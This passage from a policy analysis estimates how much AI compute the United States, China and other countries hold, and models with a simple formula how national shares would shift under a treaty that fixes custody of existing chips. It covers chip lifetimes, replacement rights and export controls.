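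This agreement is weak evidence because the article's method could have produced a total twice as high or a third lower, depending on one assumption. The article considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible for the last step. Using 10% gives 5.6 million, and using 30% gives 1.9 million. The two authors did not share their numbers beforehand, so there is no reason to suspect that one adjusted his estimate to fit the other's.

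Foreign rentals are the least certain part of the count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The upper bound is roughly what remains after subtracting the compute that American AI labs rent. According to the article, the lower figure is more likely if press reports are accurate.

Two newer estimates have higher totals, as expected with a growing stock. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relays a South China Morning Post report that the Institute for Progress puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including 1 million through foreign clouds, and forecasts 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million abroad. The Institute was calling for tighter limits on cloud access at the time. The American rental rule of November 2026 could make the foreign part of the forecast much too high.

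ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after that rule, puts remote access at about a fifth of China's compute. Among clusters large enough to train advanced models, rented compute is a third of the total, or about 1.2 million H100e. Together, these figures imply that China can use around 6 million H100e overall. ChinaTalk asks readers to treat its numbers as illustrative.

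The Institute's total is 10% of a world stock of about 45 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's is 13%. Their totals differ by more than a million H100e, but they agree that about a fifth of the compute is outside China.

There is no comparable estimate for American users. They rent most of what American cloud companies own, but those companies also serve customers all over the world. One can only say that users outside China, including Americans, use between 86 and 90% of the total.

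### What territorial custody does to the totals

By a rough calculation from ChinaTalk's April estimate, China could use 2.8 million H100e, of which about 1.8 million was on Chinese territory, including 450,000 that was smuggled. About 14 million H100e was on American territory at the time.

- Compared with everything China could use, the American stock was 5 times as large.
- Compared with what was on Chinese territory, it was 8 times as large.
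- Compared with what would be on the Chinese register if China left out the smuggled chips, it was a little over 10 times as large.

National custody would therefore give China formal control over less compute than it now uses. This is a different complaint from the one that custody would freeze today's distribution, because the agreement would start from a distribution less favorable to China than current use.

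Chinese companies could keep renting the other million, as the MIRI draft permits, but they would depend on the host state's consent as well as on American export rules. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, contain about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations with links to Chinese tenants, and Malaysia would hold recognized custody of all three.

Some American-owned chips would also be in another country's custody. Indonesia, for example, would have custody of Oracle's site in Batam and would deal with the inspectors. No one has published a total for American-owned chips abroad, so it isn't possible to say how far the American share would fall if chips were counted by custody instead of ownership. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia uses compute in American custody. The November rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, although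 ChinaTalk expects the government to address this.

Smuggled chips would count towards China's share only if China declared them, and it would have reasons not to. A declaration would confirm that American export controls had failed. It could also expose the suppliers, since the MIRI register includes serial numbers, which may identify the first buyer. Declared chips would also be subject to inspection and training limits. Epoch AI points out that reselling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so the Chinese holders would probably face less legal risk at home than the suppliers would in the United States.

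China also has reasons to declare its smuggled chips. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster above 16 H100e outside a declared facility is a violation, and for China the consequences of discovery could far outweigh the chips' value. Owners can openly earn money from declared chips, for instance by running permitted models for customers. And if the agreement tied replacements or growth to the first register, every state would want the highest possible initial count. China might then declare all its smuggled chips, and both sides might be tempted to include hardware that barely works.

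Outside estimates are too uncertain to show the other parties whether China had declared all its smuggled chips. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100e, that would be about right at the low end of Epoch AI's range, but it would leave out 1.3 million at the high end. The United States could similarly leave out chips at military and intelligence sites, although sales records make the total American stock easier to estimate.

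### Choosing the unit

All of these shares are measured in H100e. Under a strict training limit, most of the compute would go to inference. Epoch AI designed its Inference Performance Index to measure inference by estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model carries out long tasks. According to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the test case is a model that already has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request.

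The choice of unit makes a large difference for some chips. On the index, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak speed. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which provided about 73% of the world's capacity for such inference in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak compute. American export rules keep Blackwell chips out of China, apart from smuggled ones, so the lead of American over Chinese territory is probably larger in inference capacity than in H100e.

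Counting chips in H100e may understate China's capacity for inference because of Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with little computing speed to comply with export controls but a lot of memory bandwidth. China bought roughly 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100e, though ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each one counted as a full H100, China's total in April would have been 4.1 million H100e instead of 2.8 million.

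It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the index relies on modelled estimates. In a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, GB300 chips achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted. The index also ignores differences in software quality between chips, which probably overstates the performance of newer and less common makes. H100e is a reasonable unit for an agreement that mainly restricts training. If the parties intend to divide inference capacity, they should calculate the shares in both units before agreeing to any split.

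Chinese sources mostly use another unit, the exaflop, which is 10^18 operations per second. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites an official of a Chinese industry institute who put China's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, from the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. These figures may agree only by chance, because the first source reports growth of 146% over a year and the second 88%.

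Neither figure comes with a precision, meaning the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does half as many operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so 2,592 exaflops could be 2.6 million H100e at 16-bit or 1.3 million at 8-bit. If a treaty let states declare their stocks in exaflops without specifying the precision, a state could double or halve its declared figure, and so change its share, with the same chips.

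### Errors to look for

**Counting buildings.** China has 52 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 chips each, according to the official whom 24 часа cites, but the number of centers is a poor measure of their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, yet a list of sites would count each as one.

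**Counting planned sites as built.** Global Times reports that an AI campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has entered operation and has a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, but that figure doesn't show how much capacity is running. Other plans have stalled or been canceled. Oracle canceled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in November 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s into their own data centers in Southeast Asia, and the US Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have provided roughly as much compute as China rents abroad in total.

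Figures for planned capacity can also understate what a country will have. The Federal Reserve charted existing clusters and those planned up to 2030 separately, and it left China out of the planned chart because there was too little information. A reader who added the two charts together could wrongly conclude that China had stopped building.

China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to Banyan Hill's reading of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's own summary gives only China's share of compute, about 10%. Both figures can be right if the average chip elsewhere is about twice as fast as the average chip in China. That is plausible given China's slower H20s and the fact that Huawei's best chip is only about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. A treaty that set quotas in numbers of chips would hurt China as long as its chips were slower, since each would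 use up as much of the quota as a faster American one.

The stock of AI compute grows so quickly that mixing figures from a few months apart matters more than many disputes about method. ChinaTalk's April figure of 2.8 million for China is 19% of the January world total of 15 million, but 14% of the April total.

**Mixing training compute with the total stock.** Some commentators put the American advantage over China at 7 to 1 and others at 16 to 1. The 7 to 1 ratio is 72% divided by 10%, so it compares all the AI compute supplied to each territory since 2022. The 16 to 1 ratio comes from the Institute for Progress, and both ServerNews and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describe it as an advantage in compute for training. It cannot refer to the total stock, because sixteen times the Institute's own estimate for China would be 74 million H100e, far more than the whole world had.

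The difference between training and total compute explains these two ratios, but leaving out smuggled chips can produce a similar ratio. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's total compute and Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, a ratio of 13 or 14 to 1. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. A negotiator who hears a ratio above 10 to 1 should ask whether it refers to training compute and whether it includes smuggled chips.

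### The three counts compared

Shares marked "calculated" combine figures from different estimates and are rougher than the others.

| Count | United States | China | Everyone else | Date and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, customs records (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | Supply from 2022 to June 2026; the Institute for Progress has roughly 75% for the United States |
| Territory, sample of clusters (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% | 2025; shares of the sample only |
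| Owner, without smuggled chips in China's share (Epoch AI) | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Up to 24%, including smaller American owners | End of 2025 |
| Owner, with smuggled chips in China's share (calculated) | At least 71% | About 9% | Up to 20%, including smaller American owners | End of 2025; range for China 7 to 14% |
| User (ChinaTalk) | No national estimate | About 14% | About 86% together with the United States | April 2026; range for China 9 to 24% |
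| User (calculated from the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk) | No national estimate | 10 to 13% | 87 to 90% together with the United States | Autumn 2026; assumes a world stock of 45 million H100e |

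## Calculating how national shares would move

The United States starts with about 72% of the world's AI compute on its territory, China with 10% and all other countries with 18%. Whether these shares would last under national custody depends on how many chips wear out, how many new ones arrive and who receives them. A short formula combines these three factors.

### The formula

A state's share one year from now is

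s' = (s(1 − d) + n·f) / (1 − d + n)

- **s** is the state's present share of the world stock, for example 0.72 for the United States.
- **d** is the fraction of chips that owners retire during the year, because the chips broke or were no longer worth running.
- **n** is new supply during the year as a fraction of the stock at the start. If the world has 20 million H100e and factories add 10 million, n is 0.5. Replacements for retired chips count as new supply.
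- **f** is the part of new supply that goes to this state.

The top of the fraction adds the state's surviving old chips to its new ones, and the bottom does the same for the whole world. All amounts are in H100e, so one fast new chip can count as much as several old ones. The formula leaves out transfers of existing chips between states, which would be rare under custody. It also assumes that chips retire at the same rate, d, in every state, a simplification that matters a lot in one situation.

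The formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

s' − f = (s − f) × (1 − d) / (1 − d + n)

The fraction on the right is the part of next year's stock that consists of old chips. Custody fixes only who holds those chips, so a state's share of the total stock still moves towards its share of new supply. If old chips make up 40% of next year's stock, 40% of the gap between the two shares remains.

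The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They use invented values of f because explaining why new chips go where they do requires separate evidence.

### No new chips

If an agreement stops all production, n is zero and the formula reduces to s' = s. The United States keeps 72%, China keeps 10%, and the ratio stays at 7.2 to 1 for as long as any chips work.

The absolute gap shrinks, though. On a stock of 20 million H100e, the United States has 14.4 million and China 2 million, a gap of 12.4 million. If owners retire 10% of the chips each year, after five years the United States has 8.5 million, China has 1.2 million, and the gap is about 7.3 million. (Twenty million is roughly the total at the end of 2025. On the 45 million estimated for autumn 2026, the gap would fall from 27.9 to 16.5 million.)

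### Fast growth

Suppose the stock grows 2.5-fold each year and nobody retires any chips, so n is 1.5 and d is zero.

If the United States receives 78% of new chips, its share rises to 75.6% after one year and 77.0% after two. If it receives 50%, its share falls to 58.8% and then 53.5%. Every existing chip stays where it was in both cases, so a custody clause would allow either outcome.

### Slow growth

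If the stock instead grows by 20% a year, again with no chips retired, and the United States receives 50% of new chips, its share falls to 68.3% after one year. The share takes five years to fall to 58.8%, the level it reached after one year of fast growth.

The two cases give the same result because five years of 20% growth multiply the stock by 2.49, almost the same as one year of 2.5-fold growth. If no chips are retired, only the total growth matters, and each doubling of the stock halves the gap between a state's present share and its share of new supply. A doubling takes about nine months at 2.5-fold annual growth and nearly four years at 20%.

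The table gives the American share for several rates of new supply, assuming in every row that the United States gets half of the new chips.

| New supply per year | Retired per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any equal rate | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 5% of the stock | None | 71.0% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| 10% of the stock | 10% | 69.8% | 67.8% | 63.0% |
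| 20% of the stock | None | 68.3% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| 150% of the stock | None | 58.8% | 53.5% | Not projected |

Custody of existing chips therefore fixes national shares only if new supply stops, is very small, or is divided among states in the old proportions. If half of all new chips went to the United States, keeping the American share within five percentage points of 72% for ten years would require an agreement to limit growth in the total stock to about 2.6% a year, even if no chip ever failed.

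In the row with 10% new supply and 10% retirement, world compute stays constant, but the American share falls by nine points in five years because new chips make up 41% of the stock by then. A cap on the world total therefore does not freeze national shares unless the agreement also controls who gets the replacement chips.

### Freezing shares or freezing the gap

People who object that an agreement would lock in the American lead may mean the ratio between the two countries' chip stocks or the difference in the number of chips. These can move in opposite directions. The table starts from 20 million H100e, of which the United States has 14.4 million and China 2 million, and shows one year of 2.5-fold growth with no chips retired.

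| Split of new chips | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 78%, China 10% | 37.8 million | 5.0 million | 7.6 to 1 | 32.8 million |
| US 72%, China 10% | 36.0 million | 5.0 million | 7.2 to 1 | 31.0 million |
| US 50%, China 30% | 29.4 million | 11.0 million | 2.7 to 1 | 18.4 million |
| US 40%, China 40% | 26.4 million | 14.0 million | 1.9 to 1 | 12.4 million |

If China received 30% of new chips and the United States 50%, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall rapidly, even as the gap grew by 6 million H100e. Keeping the gap at 12.4 million would require both countries to receive equal amounts of new compute, which would bring the ratio below 2 to 1 within a year. An American negotiator who offered to "freeze the gap" in a growing market would therefore give up most of the lead as measured by the ratio. In a market without new chips, the gap would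 shrink while the ratio stayed the same, so a Chinese negotiator should not take a shrinking gap as evidence of convergence.

### How fast the stock is really growing

The 2.5-fold growth in the second case is close to the current rate. However, Epoch AI's published 2.5-fold trend is for quarterly sales, while the formula uses growth of the whole stock. The two rates are equal only after sales have grown steadily for a while.

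Annual sales and the total stock are growing at nearly the same rate at the moment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so vendors sold about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times what it was a year earlier. This is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI found for the year to mid-2026.

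Higher figures still circulate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI gives 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fits a single trend to quarterly sales since 2022, including 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as buyers rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. The newer figure uses only data from after that surge, so it is the better guide to future growth.

The choice of growth rate makes little difference to the result. If the United States receives half of new chips, its share of the stock after one year is 61% if the stock doubles, 58.5% if it grows 2.6-fold and 56.7% if it grows 3.3-fold.

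It is harder to know how long growth will continue at this pace. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them by the end of its July quarter. Individual suppliers can also grow unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, equal to a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025.

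Money may come to limit how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. The fast case should therefore not run for many years, since five years at that pace would multiply the stock almost a hundredfold.

But a slowdown in the market would not come close to freezing national shares. When the stock of chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the last year's purchases make up 60% of it. Suppose buyers then kept their annual spending flat. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same money would add 78% to the stock in the first year and 57% in the second. If the United States got half of the new chips, its share would fall to about 62% and then 58%. Only a deliberate limit on production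 or a collapse in spending would slow growth to the rates at which custody matters much.

### The start date

Shares can also move while an agreement is coming into force. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for the first register, and at 2.5-fold annual growth the world stock would grow by about 35% in that time. If the United States received only half of those new chips, its share would fall to about 66% by the time the registers were due.

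A production halt also would not take effect at once in data centers. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. If production had stopped then, installing the other 4 to 8 million would have increased the operating stock by between a quarter and two-thirds. A draft that freezes holdings needs to specify whether it means chips that are running, delivered, or paid for.

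### How long AI chips last

Retiring chips barely affects shares while the stock is growing quickly. If owners retired 10% of chips in the fast case, the American share after one year with half of new supply would be 58.3% instead of 58.8%. For the same reason, Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. If production stopped, however, retirement would determine how much compute each country had left.

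The evidence on how long chips last is poor, partly because different sources use "lifetime" for different things. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan at 3 to 6 years, without modelling failures. The three largest cloud companies spread the cost of servers over six years in their accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*, which predicts a move to five as Nvidia releases new generations faster. These schedules set how quickly a server's book value falls, but the server can fail before the schedule ends or keep running after it.

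The best-known failure data come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faults in the GPUs or their links caused 148 interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts this into an annual failure rate of about 9%, or 27% over three years. With compounding, the three-year figure would be just under 25%. The article also reports that an unnamed Google architect expects data center GPUs to last only one to three years.

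Nine percent probably overestimates the share of chips lost in the first year, because it counts every such interruption as a dead chip. Some may have ended with a restart or a repaired connection. But failures are likely to become more common as chips age, according to Tom's Hardware, and 54 days is too short a period to show that.

Some operators report much longer chip lifetimes. Sean Goedecke collected the evidence on his personal blog. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. An anonymous commenter described an academic cluster that had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. Companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, and the commenter's claim is an anecdote, but each of these reports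 is hard to reconcile with a lifetime of one to three years.

These rates lead to very different outcomes after a production halt. Starting from the gap of 12.4 million H100e, five years would leave:

- more than 10 million if chips failed at the academic cluster's rate
- about 7.7 million at the rate calculated from Meta's data
- about 1.6 million if a third of the chips failed every year.

The ratio would be 7.2 to 1 in all three cases. If chips fail at the same rate everywhere, chip lifetime determines how much compute a freeze would preserve and for how long, but not how unequally it would be distributed.

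Owners today probably retire most chips for commercial reasons, and that would change if new chips stopped arriving. Epoch AI found that developers of the largest models move on from a chip after a median of 3.9 years, but this figure is based on only five designs, which range from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Epoch AI assumes these developers have moved on from the A100, while Amazon apparently still runs every A100 server it bought.

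Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that the price of renting an H100 fell by 70%, from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50, and argues that demand for older chips must therefore be weaker than Nvidia suggests. But according to Epoch AI, GPU rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May because compute was scarce. A production ban would make compute far scarcer, so owners would keep chips they would replace today. The retirement rate would then fall towards the rate at which chips physically break.

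An agreement could also raise the rate. Under the MIRI draft's salvage rules, for instance, owners could not freely use parts from failed servers to keep others running.

### If one country's chips are older

Unequal retirement rates change national shares even without new chips. Suppose production stops and China loses 20% of its chips each year while everyone else loses 10%. After five years, China's share falls from 10% to 5.8%, and the American lead over China grows from 7.2:1 to 13:1. If the United States loses 20% a year instead, and everyone else 10%, the lead shrinks to 4:1. So the claim that a production halt preserves today's shares holds only if all countries retire chips at the same rate.

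If states retire chips at different rates, the formula can use the state's own retirement rate for d in the numerator and the world average for d in the denominator. When growth is fast, this changes the result only slightly. If China retired 20% of its chips and other states retired 10% of theirs, and China received 10% of new supply, its share would be 9.6% after one year.

China's chips seem to be slightly older than average. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Huawei's chips and the models that Nvidia made for the Chinese market add up to about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 56% of this dates from 2025 and 14% from before 2024, compared with about two-thirds and 8% for the world as a whole. The comparison leaves out smuggled chips, which probably include a larger proportion of recent models, so the real difference may be smaller.

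Suppose production had stopped at the end of 2025 and every chip lasted exactly five years. By the end of 2029, only the chips from 2025 would still work, and China's share would have fallen from 10% to about 8.4%. The remaining chips would all fail during 2030.

Real chips would not fail on schedule, but the example shows a problem with assuming a constant 10%. Vendors sold so much of the stock within a year or two that failures could also come close together. After a halt, world compute might stay almost unchanged for several years and then mostly disappear quickly. During that decline, small differences in age, maintenance or spare parts could shift shares considerably.

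### Replacement rights

Replacement rules would matter most in an agreement that holds the world total constant. Assume that 10% of chips wear out each year and factories make just enough to replace them.

If states have to buy replacement chips on the market, each state's share of all chips moves towards its share of purchases. If the United States buys half of the replacements, its share falls from 72% to 63% in five years, as in the table above. The MIRI draft would work roughly this way if the Executive Council limited production to replacement.

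If each state may instead replace exactly the compute it loses, measured in H100e, no state's share changes. The ratio stays at 7.2 to 1 and the gap stays at 12.4 million. Differences in chip age stop mattering, because a state whose chips fail sooner is allowed more replacements. Of the arrangements considered here, only this one keeps both the ratio and the gap constant. It can also last indefinitely, whereas a production ban lasts only until the existing chips fail.

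A right to replace chips one for one by *number* would have quite different effects, because new chips are faster. In Epoch AI's data, an Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. A state that replaced a tenth of its H100s with B200s each year would increase its compute by about 15% in the first year without owning more chips. An agreement that capped the number of chips would not cap compute unless it also stopped chips from improving.

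Counting chips by number could raise or lower China's share of compute, depending on which new chips it can get. If every state could replace all its chips with the same new model, China's share would rise from 10% to about 18%, its estimated share of the world's chips by number. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which makes new chips about 2.6 times as fast after two years. If other countries replaced all their chips with ones that much faster, while China could only get chips like those it already had, its share would drop to about 4%. The replacement clause would be the same in both cases, and only the rules on exports and chip research would differ.

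## Estimating who would receive new chips

As long as factories keep making chips, each country's share of the total stock moves towards its share of new supply. If an agreement doesn't allocate new chips, markets and national policy determine who gets them, so the distribution depends on who can design, make, buy, power and lawfully import them. Apart from electricity, nearly all of these factors currently favor the United States.

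### The American share has been rising

According to Banyan Hill, which cites Epoch AI's customs data, the United States received 60 to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's own summary gives only the cumulative share, 72%. Vendors had sold about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024, and they sold another 13 million in 2025 and probably about 13 million in the first half of 2026. Weighted by these sales, Banyan Hill's figures also average 72%. Other combinations of shares would give the same average, so this match doesn't by itself confirm the 78%, and a few large deliveries could change the share for a single half-year.

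Neither source gives yearly shares for China, but shipment numbers allow a rough estimate. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) cites the market research firm IDC, which counted 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei supplied 572,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips average about 0.6 H100e this year and provide about 80% of China's domestically made compute. Chinese-made chips would then total roughly 420,000 H100e. Nvidia's chips would add 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s and 680,000 if they were all H200s.

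On these assumptions China received between 4 and 9% of new supply, and the United States received 9 to 20 times as much. The ratio for the existing stock is about 7 to 1, so the American lead was growing. IDC does not say whether its count includes smuggled chips, and the Chinese figure could be higher if it leaves them out.

### Design, fabrication and memory

American companies lead the world in chip design. UDN's *IDC：大陸IC設計市占2026年上看45% 台灣退居全球第三* reports that IDC credits this to Nvidia, AMD and the American cloud companies that develop their own AI chips. A cloud company probably installs most of the chips it designs in its own data centers, so foreign buyers have little chance to buy them. Nvidia, by contrast, sells to almost any buyer the law allows.

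Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in speed per chip until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. It plans to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips this year, while an Nvidia rack has 72. However, all the chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed at once, while traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei's software is also less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent.

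TSMC makes the processors for the leading American AI chips and joins those processors to their memory, a step called advanced packaging. IDC forecast that TSMC's packaging capacity would grow by about 72% in 2026 and still fall short of demand. Huawei depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist through 2030 because both companies keep improving.

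Memory is an even tighter limit for China. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* finds that HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia buys it from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and from Micron in the United States. Chinese firms stockpiled around 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the last of its share in 2026.

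This stockpile makes Huawei's current production look more independent than it is. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

- 750,000 with a slower kind of memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 with HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM.

The table shows how much the forecasts for Huawei depend on memory. The second row is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's.

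| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | Just over 100,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

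The 4% figure for Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's in 2026 includes foreign and slower memory, while the 1% figure for 2028 does not, so the two don't show a fourfold decline, though people often quote them together. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would double relative to Nvidia's, from 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. The 1% is also a pessimistic forecast, since Huawei will probably keep getting some smuggled HBM and could use slower memory again.

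Huawei does somewhat better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters for inference. On that measure, its output using only Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI puts China two generations behind in HBM. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts it only one behind and says that CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, is already shipping equivalents of the type SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. If Futurum is right, Chinese chips would perform better than Epoch AI expects, but CXMT would still have to make far more HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Huawei gets from Chinese manufacturers, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

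### Who can pay and who can supply power

*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on how fast companies can add compute. In a shortage, chips tend to go to buyers who can pay more and order earlier, and American buyers are much richer. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones.

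Forecasts for the Chinese market do not suggest that this will change soon. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China will buy $67 billion of AI chips in 2030, 86% of them from Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers' sales would grow just under 30% a year, from $21 billion this year to about $58 billion. Huawei and its Chinese competitors could therefore dominate their home market while China's share of the world's compute keeps falling.

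China's advantage is electricity. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China ahead in energy and a group of countries they call the G7+ dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. But China needs more power for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. That is about twice the rule of thumb that Koopmanschap and Barten use for data centers in general.

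Counting by power also overstates China's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at around 11% in gigawatts, but Chinese companies owned just over 5% in H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The 10% figure for China is a count by territory, so it isn't the right comparison.

Horinger, a large Chinese site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, is about two years behind the world's largest AI data centers. According to Epoch AI, the largest one in August 2024 had 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger had two years later. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The largest data center had already passed that size by February 2025, so the lag would then be about three years.

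About 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use, which suggests that the operators are short of chips or customers. Power is probably not the constraint. One site can't represent a whole country, though, and the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, according to an unconfirmed report.

### Who may lawfully buy

The best Nvidia chip that Washington has approved for sale to China, the H200, is two generations behind the company's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

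Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department presumed it would deny licenses to export chips like the H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Buyers must follow screening procedures. A third party must test the chips in the United States, so they are first imported there at a 25% tariff.

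The Institute for Progress estimated in March that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, about four times the compute that China could manufacture itself in 2026. One million H200s would provide about one million H100e, or 3% of the world's new supply this year. The estimate therefore implies that China could produce only about 250,000 H100e, far below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei alone. Epoch AI includes chips made with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, which probably explains much of the difference.

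Few of these chips have reached Chinese data centers. The Commerce Department cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the firms held back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials want companies to use domestic chips. They also reportedly worry about hidden vulnerabilities, because the H200s pass through the United States before reaching China. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 have been held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Those 600,000 have about two-thirds as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make this year.

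Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It did not explain why or say whether the halt is permanent. As of early December 2026, American license policy would still allow H200 sales to China, but Beijing mostly refuses the chip.

The November rule on remote access also affects where new chips can go outside China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that advanced chips already needed a license for about 40 countries. The rule extends that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exemption for buyers with American headquarters covers all five, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the rule favors American owners there.

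The rule is also hard to avoid through intermediaries. It covers data centers whose customers train or supply models for Chinese companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that even a small amount of American hardware can bring a foreign-made product under the rule. But BIS may still change the rule, since the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

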